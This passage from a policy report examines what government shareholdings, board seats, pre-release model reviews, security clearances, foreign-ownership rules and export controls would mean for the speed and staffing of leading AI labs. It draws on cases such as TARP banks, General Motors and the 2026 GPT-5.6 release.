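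The researchers then compared banks that received directors with similar rescued banks that did not, over the four years before and after each appointment. At the banks with Treasury directors, the share of troubled loans fell by 3.4 percentage points relative to the others, and the annual return on assets rose by 1.1 points. Chief executives' pay fell by about a quarter, but their risk of losing their jobs did not rise significantly. Most of the appointees whose roles the researchers could trace sat on a board committee, usually the audit committee, which oversees the accounts.

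Only 12 of the 56 banks in the comparison had Treasury directors. The Treasury didn't choose those 12 at random, so something else about them could explain part of the improvement. The 2021 draft of *The Carrot and the Stick* said that the directors led to better performance, but the published version (Mücke, Pelizzon and colleagues, 2024) said only that the two were associated. In a summary with the same title, Pezone (2023) said that the team could not make a definitive causal claim, but thought it unlikely that the directors had destroyed value.

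Citigroup, which Pezone also discusses, is weaker evidence. As part of its rescue, the bank agreed to appoint new independent directors, and in October 2012 its new chairman, Michael O'Neill, forced out the chief executive, Vikram Pandit. Other rescued banks then began to leave the programme faster, perhaps because this frightened their chief executives. But O'Neill was a former banker who had once been a leading candidate for Pandit's job, so his decision may be a poor guide to how a government's representative would behave.

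The bank study measured profits and bad loans, not how fast the banks made decisions. The banks were also in trouble, so they may have had more obvious problems for a new director to fix than a fast-growing AI lab would. The banks' efforts to avoid government directors are probably a better guide to how a leading lab would behave. Its managers might likewise turn down money, or offer the government regular reports, to keep a government director off the board. These choices could affect the lab's speed before any director joined.

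German companies offer a larger and cleaner test of what a minority of outside directors can do, although these directors represent workers instead of a government. Many German companies must let their employees elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the executives. A 1994 reform exempted new stock corporations from giving workers one-third of the seats, unless they grew past 500 employees. Existing stock corporations still had to follow the old rule. *Labor in the Boardroom*, by Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, compared companies founded shortly before and after the reform. As a check, it also looked at limited liability companies of the same ages, whose rules had not changed.

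*Worker Voice and Firm Governance* (Jäger and Schoefer, 2026) reports that the worker directors had no detectable effect on wages, and that the data ruled out an increase of more than about 4%. Companies with worker directors had, if anything, slightly more capital, although critics had predicted that companies would invest less if workers could claim more of the returns. Jäger and Schoefer point out that the shareholders' directors can always outvote a minority of worker directors, who tend to cooperate with the rest of the board. Their research in Finland, which introduced worker representation in 1991, found small gains in wages and larger ones in productivity.

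These results count against the idea that a mandated minority of directors will slow a company down by itself. Giving workers a third of the seats did not reduce investment in Germany, and one government director on a board of nine would hold a much smaller share. But worker directors know the company from the inside, and their jobs depend on its success. They also cannot regulate it or cancel its contracts, as a government can. Managers seem to see the two kinds of director differently, since German companies didn't delay incorporation to escape the rule, while American banks tried to keep Treasury directors out. Jäger and Schoefer also list the effect on innovation, which matters most for an AI lab, as an open question.

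The US government received a majority of General Motors' shares, 60.8%, when the carmaker went through bankruptcy in 2009, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. It could choose all the first directors except one chosen by Canada's government and one chosen by a health care trust for retired workers. In its *FACT SHEET* (2009), the U.S. Department of the Treasury promised that no government employees would sit on the board, that officials would stay out of daily operations, and that the government would vote only on core matters such as the choice of directors and major transactions.

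The government used most of its influence over GM before it became the owner. In March 2009 President Obama told GM to rework its business plan and restructure faster, and two months later the company had a plan he would fund. Under that plan, GM would close 11 facilities, idle three more and build a small car in an idle American factory. The government sold its last GM shares in December 2013.

The GM case is only partly reassuring for an AI lab. The government chose to leave the managers alone despite owning a majority of the company, but it called itself a reluctant owner and wanted to sell as soon as it could. If it bought into a lab to influence the technology, it would have less reason to hold back. The 2009 promises also don't bind later administrations. Trump chose a serving official for US Steel's board, which the GM rules would have forbidden.

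## How much time do reporting and government review take?

A lab that wants to keep a government director off its board might offer officials regular reports instead. Most reports take staff time without delaying research, but a requirement to get approval first delays the release of a finished model. The work is much the same whether the government acts as an investor, a regulator or a customer.

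### Reports, inspections and approvals

Periodic reports are due on fixed dates, usually every quarter or year. Lawyers, accountants and security staff can write most of them from records the company already keeps, while researchers keep working. Suppose three people spend two weeks on each quarterly report. That adds up to 24 weeks of work a year, or about half of one person's time, which would hardly affect a lab with 1,000 technical staff. Reporting slows the lab more if the engineers in charge of a training run have to report on it, because the lab may not be able to spare them.

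A company files an event report when something specific happens, such as a break-in to its network or a test in which a model shows a dangerous ability. The report may be due within a few days or even hours, while the people who can explain the problem are usually busy fixing it. Research can continue unless officials order a stop. Some event reports cover planned steps, such as the start of a large training run. Telling the government that a run has begun takes very little time, but a rule requiring 30 days' notice could leave expensive chips idle whenever a lab wanted to start sooner.

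In an inspection, officials or outside auditors do most of the work, but staff have to find documents, answer questions and sometimes set up a copy of the model for testing. This slows research only if the inspectors need engineers or chips that the research is using. American labs already accept similar checks from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models before release. By May 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had voluntarily agreed to these tests, and CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

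A lab that needs government approval before releasing a model must wait until officials finish their own tests. How long that takes depends partly on how many testers the government has and how early they can start. The lab must keep some staff free to answer questions and fix whatever the officials object to. Everyone else can work on the next model, unless the lab also needs approval for research or for its own use of the model under review.

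### What other industries have to do

Companies in other industries have had such duties for decades. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared seven sets of American security rules for RAND, a US research organisation. The rules cover chemical plants, nuclear power, the electricity grid, health records, card payments and two groups of government contractors.

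Nuclear operators must send their regulator performance figures and report any event that could compromise security. The regulator concentrates its inspections on operators with repeated or serious problems, so one bad report can lead to much more work. High-risk chemical plants had to meet 18 broad security standards until the law requiring them expired in 2023. Each plant could choose its own methods but had to write a security plan and submit it for review. This flexibility suits businesses whose sites or systems vary, but it requires staff who can assess risks and defend their choices to an auditor. Small health care providers, which work under similarly flexible rules, told government auditors that they struggled to do this.

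Letting companies certify themselves takes the least time, but the results have been poor. The Defense Department at first let its contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked a sample and found that some contractors lacked basic login protections and did not properly secure sensitive information. Many contractors must now pass an outside assessment to win a contract. Health officials also found widespread failures once they began to audit companies that had assessed themselves. A lab that agreed to report on its own security might therefore face outside audits a few years later.

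A shortage of officials can save companies time or delay them. The office that enforces health privacy rules lost 30% of its investigators between 2010 and 2023, while reported breaches and complaints rose. It could carry out few audits, which saved companies time but left many weaknesses undiscovered. At FedRAMP, a programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, delays kept suppliers waiting for approval, and some agencies used unapproved services instead of waiting. FedRAMP is the closest of these examples to a review of AI models, because officials have to approve the product before the customer is supposed to use it.

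Mitch and colleagues also outline possible rules for AI developers. In the strictest version, a lab would register its models, assess their risks and submit a security plan. Officials would review and approve the plan, then carry out an inspection. The lab would then file quarterly risk reports and incident reports, and undergo audits and simulated break-ins by government hackers. The researchers expect this version to be the most expensive for the industry. However, they studied how well companies complied with security rules, not how quickly those companies developed products, and they interviewed relatively few current AI lab employees.

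### The June 2026 executive order

The AI security order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 allows 30 days for a review, down from 90 days, according to R&D World (2026). PBS reported that this was less time than some in the industry had expected. Trump had declined to sign an earlier version on 21 May because he feared it would get in the way of America's lead over China.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models", which are models whose hacking abilities pass a certain threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs America's electronic spying, decides which models qualify, with the help of classified tests. A lab can ask for that decision while a model is still in development. If the model qualifies, the lab can give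 the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to share the model with "other trusted partners".

The 30 days therefore come before a release to selected partners, whom the lab and the government choose together. A lab that took part in every step could wait 30 days, plus however long the partners have the model to themselves, before releasing it to the public. The order does not specify how long that second period should be. The 30 days are also a maximum, and a lab that approached officials early might have answered most of their questions by the time it finished the model.

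No lab has to take part. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval for developing or releasing models, and it sets no penalty for refusing. It also does not specify what should happen if officials find a serious problem on the last day or haven't finished their tests by then.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration completed the framework in August but had not released it by September. Conner (2026) considers the arrangement a licensing system in practice, and reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished in mid-October. A source told Fortune (2026) that only a handful of companies attended the briefing where officials discussed it. Secrecy can cause delays, because a lab that doesn't know the threshold can't tell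 whether to plan for a review. Large labs that talk to officials every week will have less trouble with this than small ones.

### How the government delayed GPT-5.6

OpenAI finished GPT-5.6 before this framework existed, so officials had to improvise. After the company showed them what the model could do, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked it to limit the launch to a small group of approved partners. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that officials intervened because GPT-5.6 had abilities like those of Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find software flaws and write attacks that exploit them. On 24 June, Sam Altman discussed the launch with Howard Lutnick,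 the commerce secretary, who wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told staff in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer", and that the company planned to start with 20 partners. When the preview began on 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. OpenAI did object to the process, saying that it kept the company's best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer networks, and that it should not become "the long-term default". The company agreed to it this time because it saw the process as the best way to reach a broad release within weeks.

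CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source said that the administration had given the company permission to go ahead, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A White House official disputed this, saying, "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI had no legal duty to wait. But the Commerce Department had effectively forced Anthropic's newest models off the market a few weeks earlier, and OpenAI could reasonably have feared the same treatment if it refused to wait.

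OpenAI released GPT-5.6 broadly on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), 13 days after the preview began on 26 June. The government probably caused most of that delay, since Altman told staff that he did not prefer a staggered release. However, OpenAI also said in its announcement that it was releasing the model in phases partly because it was uncertain how people might misuse it, and Anthropic had chosen in April to limit Mythos to selected partners. The delay could also be longer than 13 days if OpenAI held the model back before the preview while officials looked at it.

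The delay affected customers more than research. There is no sign that OpenAI stopped work on its next model, although the experts it sent to Washington had less time for other things. OpenAI also got feedback from far fewer users for two weeks, when it wanted to learn whether its new safeguards were blocking legitimate work.

Labs sometimes impose longer delays on themselves. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced it would hold back its latest model for six weeks to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company could extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A 30-day government review that ran during those six weeks would not lengthen the delay.

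### What 30 days means for a lab that releases a model every 49 days

In early June 2026, R&D World cited a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days so far that year, compared with about 170 days in 2023. At that rate, a lab releases about 7.4 models a year. If staff work on the next model during a 30-day review, each release comes out 30 days later but the lab still releases as many models a year. If they can't start the next model until the review ends, the gap grows to 79 days and the lab releases about 4.6 models a year, which is 38% fewer.

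The result depends on what counts as a new model. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026), a slightly later count that left out minor updates, put Anthropic at six major releases a year, OpenAI at five and Google at four. OpenAI's most recent gap was also longer than 49 days. Epoch AI, a research group, dates GPT-5.5 Pro to 23 April, 64 days before the GPT-5.6 preview and 77 days before its broad release. The table shows what would happen at each of these rates if all work on the next model stopped during a 30-day review.

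| Release rate | Gap without review | Gap if the next cycle waits | Releases a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median in early 2026, R&D World | 49 days | 79 days | 7.4 falls to 4.6 | 38% |
| Anthropic, SwiftAlerts | 61 days | 91 days | 6 falls to 4 | 33% |
| OpenAI, SwiftAlerts | 73 days | 103 days | 5 falls to 3.5 | 29% |
| Google, SwiftAlerts | 91 days | 121 days | 4 falls to 3 | 25% |
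| Median in 2023, R&D World | 170 days | 200 days | 2.1 falls to 1.8 | 15% |

A review of fixed length matters more as labs speed up. A 30-day review would have cut releases by 15% in 2023, but could cut them by 38% at the early 2026 median of one new model every 49 days. At that pace, a lab that kept working during 90-day reviews would always have had one or two finished models waiting for officials, and a lab that stopped for each review would have released 65% fewer models.

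A review is unlikely to stop development completely, though, because it mainly occupies security staff, testers and some of the engineers who built the model, and large labs usually have several models in progress. If each review added ten days to the next cycle, the gap between releases would rise from 49 days to 59, and the lab would release 17% fewer models. The lab might also put more improvements into each release, in which case development would slow by less than 17%.

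A ban on internal use during the review would do more damage, because labs use their own models to build the next ones. According to SwiftAlerts, for example, Anthropic's engineers use its coding tool to write software for training and testing future versions of Claude. If they couldn't use a new model until officials had finished reviewing it, research would slow. The June order contains no such ban, and its 30-day window applies only to sharing a model with others.

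### Would the government review a company it owned differently?

The government owned no part of OpenAI when it issued the June order and asked the company to delay GPT-5.6, so it was acting only as a regulator. If it became a part-owner, it might shorten its reviews to profit from earlier releases, or use its new powers to make the reviews stricter.

The 5% stake that OpenAI has suggested would give the government only a weak financial incentive to hurry the tests. If a month's delay reduced the company's value by 1%, the government would lose about $426 million on paper at the March 2026 valuation. A serious cyberattack on hospitals or power companies could cost the country far more, so even an official who cared only about public money would have good reason to finish the tests. If the government held half of the shares, as Senator Sanders proposes, its loss would be ten times larger and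 the temptation to hurry would grow. Officials already feel pressure to move quickly without a stake. Trump turned down the May version of the order because of competition with China, when the government had no shares in any leading lab.

Which department holds the shares could matter more than the money. The Commerce Department manages the government's investment in Intel, includes the office that tests AI models, and imposed the export controls on Anthropic. If it also held shares in OpenAI, one secretary would be responsible for both the value of the investment and the tests that could delay the company's products. The Treasury would have a similar conflict, because the June order made it one of the departments leading the design of the review framework. A separate fund with its own managers would reduce the conflict.

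If the other labs did not join OpenAI's plan, the government would also be tempted to clear OpenAI's models sooner than its rivals'. When labs release a model every 49 days, a two-week head start is more than a quarter of the time between releases.

Whether government ownership would make reviews stricter depends on what rights came with the shares. Officials who received reports throughout training could prepare better tests, although they might also finish them sooner. They might be more cautious if they expected the public to blame the government for harm done by a company it partly owned. But the government delayed GPT-5.6 with only a request, and a passive 5% stake would probably change little in either direction. A right to approve releases would matter more because it could turn a voluntary review into a contractual duty without a new law.

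## What must a lab set up before it can do classified work?

Classified work takes much more preparation than sending officials reports or a model to test, which a lab can do without reorganising itself. Before anyone at a lab can read a classified document, the government must clear the company, its senior managers and the staff involved. If the lab wants to store classified material on its own premises, officials must also approve its rooms and computers.

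The main rules are in Part 117 of Title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, applies them to contractors for that department and for many civilian agencies.

### The sponsor and the senior managers

A lab cannot apply for its own facility clearance. The federal rule *§ 117.9 Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR) requires a government agency or an already cleared company to sponsor it. The lab must also need classified information for a legitimate government purpose. The sponsor can act before a contract exists if the lab needs classified information to prepare its bid. A US government stake might help a lab find a sponsor.

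The lab needs three officials with clearances at the same level as its own. eCFR's *§ 117.7 Procedures* describes their jobs. The senior management official is accountable for the whole operation and must stay fully informed about the classified work. The facility security officer supervises the daily protection of classified information, and the insider threat official runs a programme to detect employees who might steal or leak it. One employee can hold more than one of these posts. A lab that processes classified information on its own computers also needs a security manager for those systems.

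DCSA also looks at anyone else who owns a majority of the company or can influence its management. DCSA may let the board exclude such a person instead of requiring a clearance, but the board's resolution must then state that the person cannot harm the company's performance of classified contracts. A board could easily say that about an outside director who attends a few meetings a year, but not about a founder who runs the research.

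A lab could avoid some of these problems by putting its classified work in a subsidiary with its own managers. DCSA assesses a parent company and its subsidiary separately, although it may decide that the parent needs a clearance too. This arrangement would leave most of the lab's organisation unchanged, but the subsidiary's staff would depend on the parent for models and chips.

According to Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, DCSA publishes no processing time for facility clearances. The agency handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 applications a year and sends 67% of them back as incomplete. Its target is to finish vetting 90% of cases within 14 days of receiving the documents. It may grant an interim clearance while investigations continue.

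### Clearing the staff

Each employee who will see classified information needs a personnel clearance. The average wait for employees of defence contractors is 197 days for a Secret clearance and 243 days for Top Secret, according to DCSA figures that ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for cleared workers, reported in 2026.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
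| Background investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision on the findings | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

These averages cover every case, whereas officials used to report only the fastest 90%, so the new figures look worse than the old ones even where nothing has changed. Still, GAO found that the average time for a first Top Secret clearance rose between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees federal vetting, lists the government's goals for the whole process in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). They are 40 days for the category that includes Secret and 75 days for the one that includes Top Secret. The council also warned that a growing number of pending cases could slow investigations again.

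A Defense Department official said that 98% of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably, according to the March 2026 minutes of NISPPAC, a committee of officials and contractors that advises on the rules (NISPPAC, 2026). Most American researchers can therefore expect to be cleared, though after a long wait. A much bigger obstacle for a lab with many foreign researchers is that normally only US citizens can get a clearance.

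DCSA can shorten the wait by granting temporary access, normally for up to a year, to citizens whose checks have turned up nothing adverse. The authority that controls access to a compartment decides whether temporary access is enough. A lab can also save time by hiring people who already have clearances. DCSA approves clearance transfers within the Defense Department in about two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). A transfer can stall if automated checks have raised an unresolved question about the person.

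### Rooms and networks

A lab with a facility clearance still needs DCSA to approve how it will protect secrets before it can store them, and the most sensitive intelligence needs specially built rooms. Industry representatives told the advisory committee that approval of secure facilities takes 12 to 18 months. DCSA authorises computer systems faster, in 64 days on average, which is within its 90-day limit.

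If someone copies a classified file to an unapproved computer, the agency that owns the information can order the drives destroyed, which can be expensive. A lab therefore has good reason to keep classified data off the computers that train its ordinary models. Training a large model on classified data would require an approved data centre, which would be much harder to arrange than an approved room.

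A lab doesn't always have to build anything, because its employees can work at a government site under that site's procedures. A pilot programme also lets small contractors and universities rent classified systems from a provider, though a leading AI lab would not count as small. Since January 2026, contractors have been able to approve some of their own storage areas if they follow DCSA's procedures.

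### Duties that continue after approval

A cleared lab must inspect its own security at least once a year, and its senior management official must certify in writing that the lab has corrected any problems. It must train cleared staff every 12 months. It must tell the FBI about suspected spying or sabotage, and report lost secrets and anything that might affect an employee's clearance. Government inspectors generally give notice, but they can arrive unannounced and examine any area the company controls.

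DCSA carried out more than 4,600 security reviews in fiscal year 2025 and documented over 800 violations, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). Security staff, not researchers, do most of the routine work. The reviews may have a stronger effect on a lab's dealings with the government, because DCSA can invalidate the lab's clearance. The lab then cannot win new classified contracts, and can continue existing ones only if the customer agrees. A lab that earned much of its revenue from classified work would find that threat hard to ignore.

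### A Gulf state fund among the shareholders

Before granting a facility clearance, DCSA checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI when a foreign investor or government could use its power over the company to get access to secrets or disrupt classified work. This applies even if the investor or government has never used that power. A US government stake would not put a company under FOCI.

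Many AI labs need more money than American investors alone will provide, so a Gulf state's investment fund is a plausible shareholder. A lab with such an investor would have to complete Standard Form 328, a declaration of its foreign interests. DCSA would consider the fund's stake and any right to choose directors, along with the lab's foreign debts, income and contracts. It would also consider the foreign government's ownership of the fund, that government's record of spying on the United States, and the sensitivity of the secrets involved.

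One question on the form covers any agreement with a foreign person. Industry representatives told the advisory committee that answering it takes months of internal work, much of it on irrelevant commercial deals. A lab with business customers worldwide would have many agreements to check. It would also have to report significant changes within 30 days, and a company that raises money several times a year could have such changes often.

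The remedy depends on how much power the fund has. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, stakes of 5% or more can require a formal remedy, and a veto over board decisions can lead to a stricter one. The table combines the rules with the comparison in DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*.

| The fund's position | Usual remedy | Effect on the board | Access to secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to choose a director, and no right to a seat | Board resolution | No new directors; the board certifies each year that the fund cannot reach secrets | No special limit |
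| A right to a board seat, but no control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared outside director | No special limit |
| Effective ownership or control | Special security agreement | Three cleared outside directors; the fund keeps one or two seats | Top Secret and some other categories may need a further government decision |
| Effective ownership or control | Proxy agreement | Three cleared proxy holders vote the fund's shares | No special limit |

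If a fund held 4% of the shares and had no board seat, the lab would probably need a board resolution at most. If the fund bought 12% and gained the right to a board seat, the lab would probably need a security control agreement. It would then have to add an American outside director with no previous connection to the lab or the fund, and set up a permanent board committee to oversee security. DCSA could also require plans for separating computer networks, monitoring communications with the fund and keeping foreign employees from information they are not allowed to see.

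The last two remedies matter only if the fund controls the lab. A special security agreement lets the owner take part in business decisions through its own directors, who cannot form a majority. Before the lab can see Top Secret information, compartmented information, nuclear weapons data or certain other categories, the government may have to decide that access serves the national interest. Other agencies control some of these categories, and eCFR's *§ 2004.34 Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* gives those agencies 30 days to agree, refuse or ask for more information.

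Under a proxy agreement, the owner gives up nearly all its power over the company. The proxy holders must be American citizens who live in the United States and have government approval. They join the board, vote the owner's shares and elect the other directors. The owner keeps a say in only a few matters, such as a merger, a bankruptcy or the sale of most of the company's assets.

Foreign state money can therefore put government directors on the board of a lab in which the US government owns nothing. The US government must approve the proxy holders, so they fit the definition of a government director. If a Gulf fund owned 60% of a lab under a proxy agreement, three people approved by the US government would hold most of the votes. Under a special security agreement or security control agreement, the government can keep a candidate for outside director off the board by refusing a clearance.

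However, these directors are private citizens whose job is to keep the foreign owner away from classified work, not to carry out the government's wishes on model releases. The proxy holders would still make ordinary business decisions, including those about budgets and chips. They might decide more cautiously than the fund would, or more slowly at first if they were new to the lab.

Reviewing FOCI and agreeing on a remedy commonly takes 40 weeks or more, according to MITRE's *Fast-Tracking Acquisition Security Transformation (FAST) Study Report* (2025). MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, did the study for the Pentagon using evidence from 105 companies, universities and industry groups. The study relied mainly on industry's account of the delays, and companies have an interest in lighter rules. But DCSA aims to put a remedy in place within an average of 45 days, so the agency also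 seems to accept that the process should be much faster.

A lab can save time by getting its clearance before it takes foreign investment. A new applicant under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cannot access classified information until measures to address the FOCI are in place. A company that already has a clearance can usually keep working while it negotiates those measures in good faith, as long as no classified information appears to be at risk.

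### How long the whole process takes

Several of these steps can run at the same time. While DCSA assesses the company, the lab can submit clearance applications for staff who need classified information to prepare a bid, although those staff can't see any of it until both the company and they are approved. FOCI negotiations can run alongside the personnel investigations. The lab can also start building secure rooms early, at the risk of wasting the money if DCSA refuses the facility clearance.

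A lab would need about 31 to 37 months to complete four steps in order: 40 weeks to negotiate a remedy for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), 243 days to get Top Secret clearances, 12 to 18 months to set up a secure facility, and 64 days to get its computers approved. If it did the first three at the same time, it would need about 14 to 20 months. These estimates are rough because they combine official averages with contractors' complaints and leave out the time for the facility clearance itself, which is unpublished.

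At the early 2026 rate of one new model every 49 days, a leading lab would release eight to twelve models during the wait of 14 to 20 months. The wait delays classified work, but researchers could keep training ordinary models because lawyers, builders and security staff do most of the preparation. Development would slow only if the lab reserved people or chips for a classified project that had not yet started.

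### How Anthropic and OpenAI entered classified work

Anthropic took a faster route by using other companies' systems. Under a 2024 deal, the data analysis company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business provided the secure software and servers that ran Claude on classified networks, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026). Until early 2026, Claude was one of very few language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks.

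A model can answer questions about secret documents without being trained on them. When an analyst asks a question, the system searches a protected library that contains only documents the analyst may see, and the model uses the relevant passages to write an answer. Such systems often delete the question and answer when the session ends. The lab can therefore supply a finished model while most of its researchers continue as before. But if the model gives bad answers, researchers without clearances can't look at them to find out why.

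Training a model on classified data would be much more disruptive. German notes that the Pentagon was reportedly discussing this, which drew immediate criticism. The model might reveal secrets to users not authorized to see them. The government would probably treat the model as classified, so only cleared staff could improve it, and the lab could not safely reuse it in its public products.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon in 2026, while Anthropic and the department were disputing how the military could use Claude. The Information reported that OpenAI seemed to have accepted at least some terms that Anthropic had rejected. After employees objected in public, OpenAI added a ban on using its models for domestic surveillance with commercially obtained data. Altman also said the Pentagon had confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services.

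A lab may need few cleared employees if partners run the secure systems. If its own engineers have to maintain a model on a classified network, they need personnel clearances and the lab needs a facility clearance. Labs can also sell to the military without doing classified work. GenAI.mil, which gives Pentagon staff access to commercial models, had more than a million users by April 2026 but handled only unclassified work.

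Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, not clearances. German reported that the Pentagon barred federal agencies and contractors from doing business with Anthropic after the company demanded assurances on both points. Anthropic sued to lift the ban, and the case was still in court in April 2026.

The dispute shows how much a lab's obligations depend on its contract. The industrial security rules did not require Anthropic to accept surveillance or weapons work. The Pentagon owned no shares in the company, but it had more leverage than most small shareholders because it could threaten the lab's sales to other agencies and to the many companies that work for them. A ban like this does not slow research directly, but the lost revenue can leave a lab with less money for chips.

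### Could the government classify a lab's own research?

Cheng and Katzke listed classifying a lab's own research among the tools the government could use, but existing law makes this difficult. Only a US official with written authority can classify new information, according to the eCFR. Executive Order 13526, which governs most classification, requires that the government own, control or commission the information. It also bars the classification of basic scientific research that has no clear connection to national security. The government therefore could not normally classify a training method that a lab developed with its own money.

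Owning 5% of the lab probably wouldn't change that, because shareholders don't own a company's information. A research contract could, because an agency that paid for a new training method, or acquired control of the results, could argue that the method was eligible for classification. A president could also amend the order, although the change would have to survive a court challenge.

Classification can also spread from a contract into a lab's other work. Employees must mark as classified any new material that repeats or restates classified information. If the NSA gave a lab secret details of how its model could attack a computer network, the engineers' notes on how to fix the problem might become classified. The engineers might then be unable to explain the fix to colleagues who work on the next public model.

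Nuclear weapons are the main exception to the principle that private research starts out unclassified. The Atomic Energy Act treats information about their design as secret from the moment someone creates it, and the government has long applied this rule to private work. Congress has passed no similar law for AI. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep a patent application secret even if the invention was developed privately, but a lab can usually avoid this by not seeking a patent.

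A law that made AI research secret from the start would face constitutional objections, because the First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to stop publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so no higher court decided whether the nuclear secrecy law could be used to block publication.

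Both cases were about publication, but leading labs already keep many of their best methods to themselves. They would worry more about an order that stopped their own uncleared researchers from using those methods. Courts have rarely had to decide how far the First Amendment protects technical discussion inside a company. The Fifth Amendment might help, because it requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that trade secrets can count as property. But a lab that won on that basis might get compensation instead of permission to keep using its research.

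The government could more easily enforce the restrictions if the lab had agreed to them. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a secrecy agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without the required review, even though the government did not claim in the case that the book contained classified information. A court might not treat a company's investment agreement the same way, but a lab that accepted government control over its research results in return for money would have a weaker case than one that had not.

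## How do clearance and nationality rules divide a lab's staff?

A lab that takes on classified work has to separate the staff who may see the material from those who may not, and citizenship determines much of this split before any background check begins. Export rules can also divide staff, even at a lab that does no classified work. In June 2026 the US government used these rules to cut off Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's two newest models.

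### Who can hold a clearance

The industrial security rules limit personnel clearances to US citizens, including naturalized ones, so a researcher from India who became a citizen last year can apply. Foreign relatives, property or a second passport may lengthen the investigation or lead to a refusal, but they don't automatically disqualify anyone. A permanent resident can't get a clearance even after 20 years in the country.

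The rules allow one narrow exception, called a limited access authorisation. The government can grant it to a non-citizen with rare skills urgently needed for a particular contract, if no suitable citizen is readily available. It covers information only up to Secret level, and only if the government could release that information to the person's own country. It doesn't cover intelligence information or nuclear weapons data. A lab might get an authorisation for a leading expert on a single technique, but it couldn't get them for a quarter of its researchers.

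### Export rules reach people who do no classified work

American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States as an export to that person's country. This "deemed export" can happen when an engineer shows a colleague a file. The rule's definition of "foreign person" excludes permanent residents and protected people such as refugees, so permanent residents can work freely with export-controlled technology even though they can't get a clearance.

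| Employee | Personnel clearance | Deemed-export rule |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen, wherever born | Eligible | Does not apply |
| Permanent resident or refugee | Not eligible, apart from the rare limited authorisation | Does not apply |
| Citizen of a partner country on a work visa | Not eligible, apart from the rare limited authorisation | Applies, but an exception may remove the need for a licence |
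| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Not eligible, and a limited authorisation is very unlikely | Applies, and the lab will usually need a licence |

Most of a lab's employees never need controlled technology, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026). But the article notes that a chipmaker can lock its secret designs in a folder and record who opens it, while an AI model can produce controlled information on demand. A researcher testing whether a model can help design a chemical weapon might receive an answer that counts as controlled technology, even if the model itself is not controlled.

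If the government puts a model under export controls, every tool that uses the model becomes a compliance problem. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned companies that a deemed export could occur when their software automatically sends a foreign employee's request to a controlled model (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A lab that uses its current models to build its next ones would have many such tools to check.

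### How many researchers the rules affect

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that roughly 70% of leading AI researchers based in the United States were born or educated abroad as of July 2023, according to Just Security. The share whose nationality bars them from a clearance is smaller, because the 70% includes immigrants who have become citizens and Americans who took a degree in another country. If half of the 70% were US citizens, the rules would bar 35% of the researchers from a clearance. The share who count as foreign persons under the export rules would be lower, because some of the non-citizens would be permanent residents, whom those rules don't treat as foreign persons.

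The Global AI Talent Tracker, from the think tank MacroPolo, found that 38% of researchers who published at leading AI conferences in 2024 had taken their first degree in China, up from 29% five years earlier. These newer figures don't measure citizenship either, and they cover researchers all over the world, so they don't describe American labs. But they suggest that the hardest cases under the export rules are becoming more common.

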